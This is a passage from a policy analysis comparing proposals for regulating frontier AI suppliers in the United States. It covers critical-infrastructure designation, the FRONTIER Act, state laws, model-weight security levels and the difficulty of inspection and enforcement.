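In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that sectors such as energy and water already have. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises the argument that one attack on a supplier could spread through many industries, and that much of the supply is in one country. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead, although the Commerce Department and the Treasury already have large roles in AI policy and might resist. The status would make federal help available but would not by itself oblige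 suppliers to do anything, so it belongs with RAND's fourth model.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Weight security | Continuity of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted, with Illinois audits from 2028 | Suppliers publish their own measures | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Published measures and yearly audit, with federal minimum requirements | Outages are not critical incidents |
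| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | Safety plans and outside evaluators | A judge must approve a federal order to halt a model |
| November framework | Published plan | Required safeguards, checked by resident examiners | Not covered |
| Critical-infrastructure status | Advocacy proposal | Federal help | Federal help against attacks that could spread |

Advocacy groups want Congress to adopt binding rules. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), they asked for standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January and may find some Republican support, but Trump has opposed measures that could slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities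 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain for the same reason.

### How far the comparison holds

The small number of suppliers makes inspection easier than in any of the older industries. The EU's AI safety team of 38 would have more than seven people for each of five suppliers, while the American health department had one investigator for every 16,000 organisations. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. But having so few suppliers also makes punishment harder. The Pentagon can drop one contractor among thousands, but it needed months to stop using Claude. Fines and limits on training suit this market better than withdrawing a licence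 to sell.

Speed is the more serious difficulty. Outside checks under the defence rules began almost eight years after the deadline for compliance, while AI models change several times a year. Rules that set a goal, such as stopping a particular class of attacker, go out of date more slowly than lists of measures. But enforcing them requires inspectors who know the subject, and suppliers employ many of the people who do.

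There is also no agreed way to measure AI safety. Khan points out that nobody has settled how to test for loss of control, and that there are no certified assessors. If Congress overrode the state laws before federal tests existed, it would remove working rules without replacing them. Anthropic concedes in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that "the discipline of evaluating and governing it is young".

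This objection is much weaker for weight security than for model behaviour, because RAND's experts disagreed seriously only above SL3. NIST's catalogue of controls has been in use for years, and auditors already know how to check most of them. A law could require SL3 now and leave the higher levels until engineers agree on them. The defence audits are a reason to start with the simplest controls, because contractors had claimed to have those and did not.

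The other industries also had obvious failures. The 2003 blackout affected fifty million people, and Congress changed the law within two years. A theft of model weights would cause no such disruption, and people harmed by someone's use of the stolen copy might never learn where it came from. Legislators who wait for an equivalent event in AI may not recognise it when it happens.
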